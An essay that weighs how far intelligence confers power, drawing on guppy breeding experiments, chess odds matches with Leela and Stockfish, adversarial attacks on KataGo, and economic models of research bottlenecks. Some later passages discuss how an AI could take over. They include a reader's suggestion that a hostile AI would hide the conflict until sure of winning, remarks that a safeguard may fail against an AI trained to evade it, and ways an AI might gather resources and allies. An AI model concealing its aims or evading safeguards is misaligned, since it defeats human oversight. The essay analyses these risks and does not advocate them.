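Species differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what a bigger brain does for any of them. Selective breeding avoids some of this problem by changing the brain while leaving most of the animal as it was. In 2011 Alexander Kotrschal's team in Sweden began breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for the size of their brains relative to their bodies. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The team had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first. They started with three populations of 75 pairs, and in each population they raised a large-brained line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains and a small-brained line from the offspring of the 15 with the smallest. After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative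 brain size but not in body size.

In the first results, from 2013, large-brained females did better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. They also had smaller guts, and the large-brained lines produced about 15% fewer offspring. Healy and Rowe doubted that the learning test showed what the team thought it did, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the result in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Brain size is a rough measure of ability. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons, but that the extra neurons did not predict how the fish went about a harder learning task.

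For the predator test, the team built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half of them from the large-brained lines. After a few weeks they added one pike cichlid, which eats guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that this made them easier for the cichlids to see.

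So a brain roughly a tenth larger saved about seven females in every hundred, and half of the larger-brained females still died. The guppies also had almost as much food as they could eat, so the experiment measured the benefit of a bigger brain when the extra energy it uses hardly mattered. The team thinks the survival gap might be wider in the wild, where a better brain could also help with finding food. It might also be narrower, for the same reason that brains are small on small islands. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes a later experiment with less clear results. After exposure to predators, the large females that survived had relatively bigger brains than the controls, but the small survivors had relatively smaller ones.

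Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. They offered the flies orange and pineapple foods, one of them made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both flavours without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which food to avoid therefore left more descendants, and over the generations the flies became better learners. In *A Fitness Cost of Learning Ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki made larvae from these lines compete for food with larvae of another strain. When food was scarce, they did worse against that strain than larvae from ordinary lines did. The larvae weren't facing the task their ancestors had been bred on, so their learning ability put them at a disadvantage before they had any use for it.

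Better learning can have other drawbacks, such as a shorter life. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from lines with improved learning lived about 15% less long. Flies from other lines, bred for long life, learned almost 40% less well when young. The drawback was much smaller in a parasitic wasp. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that fast-learning wasps lived as long as others and carried as many eggs. But their learning ability faded once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that it had some disadvantage.

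Selective breeding produced guppies with larger brains in only a few generations, so wild guppies' brains were far smaller than the species' maximum. Natural selection had much longer to produce the same change. The most likely reason it hadn't is that, for a guppy in a Trinidadian river, the benefits of a larger brain didn't make up for having 15% fewer offspring.

### Big brains in the wild

People have moved thousands of animals to places where their species had never lived, and these releases make a rough natural experiment. *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (Sol et al., 2005) examined more than 600 introductions of birds around the world. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to be the species that biologists had seen inventing new ways to feed, which suggests that their brains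 were the reason they succeeded. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found the same link between invention and success across 247 species.

Larger brains have not always helped introduced species. *Smart Moves* reports that they helped amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions, but that smaller-brained species did better in Australasia, possibly because food there is too scarce to support a large brain. Among parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order* detected no effect of brain size. Only the time since a species was first introduced predicted its success, although the analysis was simple. Parrots are all fairly clever, so they may vary too little for an effect to show.

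A large brain looks most like a disadvantage when it comes to extinction risk in mammals. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 species using a method that separates direct from indirect effects. Across the full set of species, brain size had no direct effect on risk. But species with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both were associated with higher risk. A population that breeds slowly struggles to replace the animals that hunters kill. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk, and the analysis doesn't explain why.

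Further back in time, the relationship reverses. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Relative to body size, the survivors' brains were 53% larger after adjusting for the broad group each species belongs to, or 14% larger after fully adjusting for how closely the species are related. Body size mattered more than brain size. The paper also mentions a hypothesis that dingoes drove thylacines, the marsupial "Tasmanian tigers", from mainland Australia partly because dingoes had larger brains, which would make this a case of competitive exclusion by the cleverer species.

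These two results are compatible. Many of the large, small-brained mammals are already extinct, so comparisons of living mammals leave them out, and rifles and bulldozers are different threats from spears and changes in climate. Eric Abelson's work on carnivores shows a similar pattern. For most of the last 40 million years, carnivores with bigger brains were less likely to go extinct, but among living mammals, bigger brains are associated with endangerment. In UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, Abelson attributes the reversal to humans, who have "completely changed the landscape of extinction". An ability that helps an animal cope with droughts and leopards may not help it much against a far more capable species that wants the same land.

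### Chimpanzees and leopards

A common argument that a superintelligence would dominate humans is that humans dominate chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards that share their forests, yet leopards still kill them. The essay's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern of smarter animals being safe from less smart ones, or of the smartest species in an area controlling it. Human dominance therefore looks more like the result of crossing a threshold than the top of a smooth trend. There may be another threshold between humans and AI, but the author sees no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

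The essay is right that the smarter animal doesn't always win, but intelligence may still make a steady difference below the human level. A leopard has claws and teeth that a chimpanzee lacks, so the outcome of a contest between them depends on more than intelligence, and a less intelligent chimpanzee might get eaten more often. The guppies are a fairer comparison because they differed in little except their brains and (among males) their colours. Together with the introduced birds, they suggest that extra intelligence usually gives an animal a modest advantage, which other differences often outweigh. Those results give no reason to expect a species that builds cities.

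Humans were already more powerful than chimpanzees before they began farming. Our species is some 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past numbers of large animals from the genomes of living species, and it links their decline to the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than to climate. The declines had become general by about 32,000 years ago, so people with stone tools were already reducing the numbers of animals such as elephants and bison, something chimpanzees have never done to leopards. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a reader of the essay, therefore goes too far when he says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. His argument works better for the period since farming began.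 Human brains have not grown in that time, so bigger brains can't explain the huge growth in human power.

### Why clever explorers starved

If brains didn't change, people's knowledge must have. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate because they learn from one another so well that useful knowledge builds up over generations, beyond what any individual could work out. Biologists call this cumulative culture. Henrich's best-known evidence comes from explorers who died in places where local people lived well.

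In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people made food from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them but skipped some of the preparation. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha method, which included grinding the plant with plenty of water, probably made it much safer. Wills wrote in his journal that he was growing weaker although he had plenty to eat. He and Burke died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

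Sir John Franklin's expedition ended even worse. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and in April 1848 the 105 men still alive set out on foot. All of them died in a region where the Netsilik Inuit raised families. The case supports Henrich's argument less clearly than he suggests, because the men lacked seals to hunt as well as knowledge. The island fed only a small population, and even expert seal hunters might have failed to feed 105 more men.

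The case of Burke and Wills is the better test of what intelligence can do on its own. They could have survived with the means at hand, and they had every reason to look for a way. Wills was intelligent and a trained surveyor. But nardoo poisoning takes weeks to show and looks like ordinary starvation, so the explorers got almost no useful feedback. A superintelligence in their position might have suspected the plant sooner. Without a laboratory or any knowledge of vitamins, though, it would have had to run the same slow experiment on the same three men, or do what King did and rely on people who already knew.

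Knowledge like this can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They were as intelligent as the generation before them, but they couldn't reinvent the kayak. By Henrich's account they went without kayaks and bows for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

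### Culture needs a brain too

An obvious objection to Henrich is that people can only inherit knowledge if their brains let them understand speech, copy a long series of actions and understand what a teacher means. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home, much like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Viki had access to human culture but couldn't absorb it. A good brain isn't much use without culture either, as Wills's experience with the nardoo shows, so human power seems to require both.

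So the cultural explanation is compatible with the one based on intelligence, because it identifies which kind of intelligence mattered. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about level with the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far ahead at learning by watching someone else. Henrich adds that chimpanzees can beat people at some games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. However, *A model for brain life history evolution* describes a mathematical model in which brains of about ancient human size evolve in creatures that only have to get food from a difficult environment, with no social competition or cumulative culture. The model shows how large brains could have evolved without culture, but it doesn't explain how people could have built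 ships without it.

A small improvement in learning can produce a divide like the one between humans and chimpanzees, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let K be the number of useful techniques a group knows. Each generation discovers a new techniques from scratch, discovers a further bK by building on old ones, and forgets lK because somebody copies badly or dies too soon. The next generation therefore knows

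K + a + bK − lK.

If a = 1, b = 2% and the group forgets 3% of its techniques in each generation (l), K levels off at a/(l − b), which is 100. If slightly better memory and clearer speech reduce forgetting to 1%, discovery outpaces loss, and nothing in the model stops K from growing. Starting from 100, the group knows nearly 1,400 techniques after 200 generations and more than 10,000 after 400, which is about 10,000 years. By then, a slight difference in memory and speech would have made the two groups look like different kinds of creature.

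The model leaves out nearly everything, including population size, which affects how many people can discover and remember things. But it shows that a smooth trend in ability and a sharp threshold in power can both be real, though the LessWrong essay treats them as alternatives.

People used accumulated knowledge to loosen the constraints on animals one at a time. Cooking and better hunting brought in more energy for each hour of work, which helped to fuel the brain. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes two ways our ancestors could have met the brain's energy needs, by shrinking the gut as food improved or by taking in more energy overall. Slow growth was harder to avoid. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* notes that humans mature late and depend on others for years, yet have short gaps between births. A chimpanzee mother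 raises her young largely alone, whereas a human mother can have another baby while relatives help to feed the last one. People protected themselves from most predators with spears, fire and large groups, and farmers replaced wild rivals with crops. Humans still face trade-offs, so they are not Darwinian demons. Parents have to choose between having more children and giving each child more, and a few centuries ago a bad harvest could still kill a large part of a kingdom's population.

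### From evolved brains to built ones

Most of the drawbacks found in these experiments come from having a body that eats, grows and breeds. AI has other drawbacks, and comparing them requires evidence on AI itself. A line of guppies whose brains use a lot of energy must benefit from them in every generation or die out, but a company can fund a machine for years before it does anything useful. Designers can therefore get through unproductive stages that natural selection could not. For this reason, the rarity of high intelligence in nature is weak evidence that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

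The animal evidence also covers a narrow range. The guppies' brains differed by 9 to 15%, which is too small a difference to extrapolate to a machine that outperforms thousands of experts. The only known jump of anything like that size is the human one. Some people draw further encouragement from it, arguing that a species would start to build a civilisation as soon as it was barely able to, so humans are probably close to the least capable creature that could. This is a good reason to think more capable creatures are possible, but it is little evidence of how much they would gain from being more capable.

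One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI could copy itself, with everything it has learned, in seconds or minutes. The essay's author accepts that AI would probably be much better than people at passing on knowledge, but suspects that this gap is smaller than the one between passing on knowledge and hardly doing so at all. In the model above, a group that stopped forgetting would grow its knowledge by 2% a generation instead of 1%, which is faster but doesn't cross a new threshold. Shorter generations would make far more difference. At 1% a generation, knowledge takes about 70 generations to double, which is some 1,700 years for people and 70 days for a system whose generations last a day.

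That calculation assumes that discoveries arrive as fast as the generations do, and the case of Burke and Wills suggests that they may not. Today's language models have a huge advantage over the two explorers because they are trained on much of what humanity has written. Another reader of the essay doubts that the same program would have achieved much in 1950, with no internet to learn from. When nobody has written the answer down, an AI has to find it by experiment like anyone else, and a food that takes weeks to poison a person will still take weeks however fast the AI thinks.

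## How far skill makes up for missing pieces in chess and other games

The animal experiments could change a brain only slightly, and the change usually affected the rest of the animal too. In chess, we can vary resources separately from skill by having the stronger player start with pieces missing, a handicap called odds. The rules stay the same and the two sides can play hundreds of games, so we can measure how much extra material makes up for a given difference in skill.

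Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. Someone rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Between a club player rated 1100 and a master rated 2200, D is 1,100. Since 10^2.75 is about 562, the club player can expect to score about one point in every 563 games. The best people have ratings a little above 2800. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, and the club player's expected score against it is about one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is unreliable over such large gaps, but nobody doubts who would win.

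### Hoel's no-win games

Hoel uses games with a handicap to argue that sometimes no path to victory exists. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel imagines a superintelligence 100 times smarter than people at everything, and gives it only a king and pawns at chess. Even a player with little practice could trade off the pawns and win. In the video game StarCraft, players gather resources and build armies. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently, because a machine that thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for its mines and factories. Hoel also imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation with whatever it starts with, and compares this to starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map covered with enemy bases.

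The chess example is convincing because anyone who plays can check it. The other two are guesses about how much a handicap matters, and Hoel doesn't test them. Hoel also argues that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because chance errors build up and sheer numbers start to decide the outcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay that draws lessons from chess programs, describes the opposite trend. Perfect play can't beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, but the best programs beat everyone at chess, so the smarter side may gain more in more complex games.

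### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) describes games that the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, played against full-strength Stockfish at several handicaps. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time, although this figure seems to come from only a handful of games. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2%. Stockfish won every game it started without a knight.

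titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the traditional values, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so Stockfish had 30 without its queen. If the players trade off all their knights and bishops, the score becomes 27 to 18, and the human's lead grows from 30% to 50%. Trading also leaves the stronger player with fewer ways to set traps.

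The extra rook helped much less than its value suggests. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, so titotal was in effect facing Stockfish on equal terms in the opening. By the time the rook came into play, titotal had lost most of the lead. Extra resources give little protection if they can't reach the place where the contest is decided.

titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. That is right, but the experiment was a poor guide to how large the imbalance has to be, and its own numbers contain a clue. An even score with two extra bishops implies that they made up for about 2,450 Elo points. Yet titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who puts a knight at perhaps 600 points when a player rated 2400 gives it to one rated 1800. It is worth even less among weaker players, who often lose pieces by accident.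 Two bishops are worth more than a knight, but not four times as much. Stockfish was probably throwing away much of its advantage, because its programmers had built it for even games.

### Training a program to play from behind

An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply to every move. This works well in an even game, but in a lost position every move fails against perfect play, so the program has no basis for favoring the moves that people find hardest to answer. Suppose it can either play a quiet move, which gives it a 5% chance of beating a human opponent, or set a trap, which wins unless the opponent finds the only correct reply and loses at once if they do. If the opponent finds that reply 60% of the time, the trap gives the program a 40% chance of winning, but a program that assumes perfect replies will still play the quiet move.

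*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates the same problem with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but doesn't exploit anyone else. Against someone who plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, a player who always chooses paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter. But the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

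In 2024 volunteers applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that had learned by playing against itself. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that they trained it further on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. They had previously relied on a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as the weaker player. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that contempt worked badly when several pieces were missing, and that Leela sometimes played as though its absent bishops were still on the board.

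Longer searches could even make Leela play worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested it at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Its win rate rose from 23% when it examined 100 positions per move to 35% at 800, then fell to 25% at 20,000. The deeper search kept finding the opponent's best replies, so Leela rejected traps that would have worked. Joshi changed the search so that, after examining an opponent's turn a set number of times, it stopped revising the probability of each reply. Leela kept improving its own moves while still allowing for human-like mistakes, and its win rate at 20,000 positions rose to 82%. Against people online, the change added about 150 Elo points.

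The missing queen and the opponent had not changed, so the earlier win rates measured how well one program played the position, not the best result anyone could get from it. In the model of reachable outcomes, V had been far below V*. The same was true of Stockfish's results against titotal.

### Grandmasters at knight, rook and queen odds

Before this training, grandmasters usually won at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four who beat the program Komodo between 2020 and 2022. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares Leela's matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, David Navara before the training and Awonder Liang after it. Marcogio9 reports an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman posted the results against Joel Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight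 Odds Classical match*, where Blass (2025) discusses them. Kaufman (2025) gives the results against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Date | Program | Grandmaster | Minutes + seconds per move | Program's score at knight odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo | Smerdon | 15 + 10 | 1–5 |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon | Wirig | 15 + 10 | 3–6 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon | Perelshteyn | 15 + 10 | 2–4 |
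| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon | Finegold | 15 + 10 | 2–4 |
| March 2024 | Leela before odds training | Navara | mostly 3 + 2 | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Leela after odds training | Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela after odds training | Liang | mostly 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Leela after odds training | Benjamin | 60 + 30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Leela after odds training | Caruana | 3 + 2 | 8.5–0.5 |
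| 2025 | Leela after odds training | Nakamura | blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |

Caruana was second in the world rankings at the time. Nakamura, another of the world's best players, expected a missing rook to make much more difference than a missing knight. He also had the advantage of moving first in eight of the fourteen games Leela played against him without a rook. Leela still won that match 9.5–4.5, with three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move. Playing without its queen in even faster games, Leela drew a match with Nakamura. Kaufman also reports that Leela, without its queen, won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 one-minute games against players rated over 3000 on the chess site Lichess, where ratings run well above official ones.

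In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, who had three minutes per game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several days later Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so the change usually gave a winning player over a minute of extra time. For the next challenge Leela gave up two knights, and Kaufman returned to three minutes with no extra seconds.

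### What time to think is worth

Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that blitz proves little because people make careless mistakes when they have no time to think. This is a good objection because Leela usually moves within a second or two whatever the time limit, so a longer game helps only the human. Kaufman accepts that Leela's performance rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

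The match with Benjamin, who was rated 2473, was the first test at an hour or more per player. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, Leela's operators raised the number of positions it examined per move from 20,000 to 30,000, and Leela lost none of the remaining five games. Five games are too few to tell whether the change made the difference.

A tournament on 29 November 2025 gave much better evidence. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players met at a chess club to play Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Playing at the club ruled out cheating. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in these games had an average official rating of 2166, so a player rated about 2320 would be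 expected to score the same against them with all the pieces. Many of the opponents were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%.

Leela's blitz results at rook odds against some of the world's top 50 players correspond to a rating of about 2909, roughly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent scores about 3% on average. The Leela team's rule of thumb is that each point of missing material lowers its rating by roughly 70 Elo points. If that applies here, the extra time to think in Jerusalem was worth nearly as much to the humans as an extra queen.

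*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers a much wider range of players. It charts online games by the human's rating, the time limit and 14 handicaps, from Leela missing both knights to Leela missing its queen and both rooks. The charts probably make Leela look too good, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, and many copy Leela's fast pace. A reader adds that players may also resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings. The author guesses that ratings for Leela estimated from these games are a couple of hundred points too high.

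Another reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, had lost to Leela several times at queen odds. When Leela instead started without its bishops and knights, this reader won after about nine games. Leela still had its queen and both rooks, but after trading off some of these, the reader could check each of Leela's few possible moves for danger. This supports the idea that intelligence helps more when there are many options, and shows how a weaker player can take away that advantage by trading pieces.

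### How large the handicap has to be

In chess, no player is skilled enough to overcome every handicap. A player with only a king, for example, can't checkmate anyone. But even people who know chess well have misjudged where the limit lies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* counts each pawn as about 200 Elo points and estimates that without its queen, AlphaZero, a chess program rated around 3500, would play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should therefore "reliably crush" it. But by late 2025, people needed to be close to international master level, around 2400, to break even in blitz against Leela, another chess program, when it started without its queen.

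The essay's conclusion may still hold for slow games. If Leela's queen-odds performance also fell by about 600 points, it would play like someone rated about 1800, and a grandmaster would score about 98%. But the essay's method was still wrong. No fixed number of Elo points per piece applies to every opponent, because the best result the stronger player can reach depends on how well the other side uses its advantage. A missing knight is probably enough to lose against perfect play, while a beginner may lose even with an extra queen.

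Leela has also surprised its own developers. According to *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, they expected one version to be about even with players rated 2400 on Lichess when it gave them a knight. By July 2025 it was beating such players heavily while giving them two knights. But in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating with two knights missing was 1743, far below what its faster games had suggested. That rating is based on five games, three of them against players aged 12 or 13.

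The larger errors have been underestimates of the program. Stockfish lost to an amateur at queen odds in 2023 because nobody had trained it to play from behind, but someone watching could reasonably have concluded that even a superhuman player couldn't overcome the loss of a queen. Similarly, a safeguard that stops today's AI systems may not stop one trained specifically to get past it, so its success is open to doubt unless someone has tested it against such a system.

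### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A superhuman program can also lose to a much weaker player without a handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public for the board game Go. The attacking program learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

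The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. Otherwise, the attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Human experts have learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

This is a counterexample to the search claim when the claim is restricted to Go. KataGo missed a move that would have saved the stones, even though a novice can learn to spot the danger. KataGo is not a superintelligence, because it can only play Go, but it shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still overlook plans that they find easily.

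The weakness has been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already made, added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games. The second repair put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which didn't remove the weakness either. The repairs did make some attacks less reliable when KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need a significant change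 in design.

The attack on KataGo and Leela's success at odds both came from practising against a particular kind of opponent until its typical mistakes became clear. Both people and AIs can use this technique. An AI may learn a great deal from records of human behaviour, and the LeelaPieceOdds author suggests that Leela could improve further by studying an opponent's past games. People can copy an AI and attack it thousands of times in tests, but an AI can't rehearse a conflict with the whole of humanity. KataGo's attackers also benefited from an opponent that never changed, whereas an AI that learned during the contest might stop falling for a trick after one loss.

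### From the board to the world

Chess leaves out several things that could favour the smarter side. titotal lists secret information, new technology, a far wider choice of strategies, and the chance to win over opponents. He also notes that human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. In chess, both players see the whole board and know that they are playing. One of titotal's readers argues that a hostile AI would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. If it could, people might never get to use most of their advantage, like the rook that stays in the corner until it is too late.

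Other differences favour people. titotal points out that the imbalance could be much greater than a queen if the world's armies faced an AI that still depended on humans for its electricity and computers. People could also get help from other AI systems. Kaufman refuses the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess program, because a player with an extra queen who consulted even an ordinary one would almost certainly win, but nobody would enforce that rule in a real conflict. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't.

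The biggest difference between chess and the real world is that a chess player's resources can hardly grow. A player can gain a piece only by promoting a pawn, so one who starts without a queen usually stays without one. Outside chess, an AI might earn money, acquire more computing power or win allies before anyone opposed it, and its opponents could add to their resources too. We can't predict the outcome from an AI's starting resources alone, because much depends on how fast each side can acquire more.

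## Models of research and growth when thinking is cheap

An AI that starts with few resources can acquire more only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Economists have long studied what happens when one input to production becomes plentiful and the others don't. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats thinking as one of these inputs in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task requires. His example, which Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good.

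Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can add. Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex to predict well. People may resist a change, or a process may require their involvement. The fifth factor is that the laws of physics can't be broken. Shortages of time and data are resource constraints, while resistance from people is a competition constraint. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator, lets readers see how the five factors affect different fields.

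Amodei thought that, despite bottlenecks, AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Much of this disagreement is about how easily thinking can replace the other things a task needs.

### How far thinking can replace equipment

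Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly doesn't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker.

The standard formula for output Y from equipment K and thinking L, with equal weights, is

Y = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

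At σ = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, which is √(K × L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Thinking then becomes a million times more plentiful while the equipment stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent on each input is −1, and output rises to 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.000001), or almost exactly 2. Other values of σ give very different results.

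| Elasticity σ | Output after a millionfold rise in thinking | Most that any amount of thinking could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | about 250,000 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high, so abundant thinking could achieve a lot even if thinking and equipment are complements. The formula also holds σ constant however much the inputs change. Nobody has seen thinking become a million times more plentiful, so an estimate of σ based on ordinary price changes may be wrong for an increase that large.

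### When part of the job is waiting

A simpler model divides a research project into thinking and waiting for experiments. Suppose waiting takes a tenth of the time. If an AI thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces, the project takes 0.9/s + 0.1 of the original time. Thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. No speed of thought can make it more than ten times as fast. If waiting takes half the time, the project can be at most twice as fast, which is the same limit as in the first row of the table because the two formulas are then identical.

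This limit applies only while the project needs the same experiments. If a researcher chooses experiments well enough to need half as many, the waiting falls to a twentieth of the original time and the limit rises to twenty. AI may already be better than people at some of these choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of its Claude models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and one tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time.

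Simulations can replace some experiments if the simulations are accurate enough. A researcher can also switch to a method that gives quicker results. Someone studying ageing can use worms that live about three weeks instead of mice that live two or three years, although a treatment that works in worms is less likely to work in people than one that works in mice.

Work that only people can do limits how much research can speed up, just as waiting does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that complement each other, and separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need a person. In the waiting model, if people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can become at most ten times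 faster, even if AI becomes a million times more efficient. Reducing their share to a hundredth would raise the limit to 100 times.

### Why feedback is faster in some fields

A computer can often check a formal proof within minutes, whereas a trial of a drug to prevent dementia can't finish until some of the volunteers grow old. Suppose a project needs 100 rounds of testing, and the results of each round determine the next. The testing takes under two hours if each round takes a minute, but more than eight years if each round takes a month, however quickly an AI plans the next round.

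Extra equipment can sometimes save time. Suppose a chemist wants to find the best of 1,024 temperature settings for a reaction, and each test shows only whether the best setting is above or below a certain point. Running one test at a time and halving the range each time takes ten rounds. Running 31 tests at once cuts the range to a thirty-second of its size, so the chemist needs only two rounds and 62 tests. Running 1,023 tests at once takes one round. Finishing in a tenth of the time takes about 100 times as many tests, so this method suits an AI with a large laboratory much better than one without.

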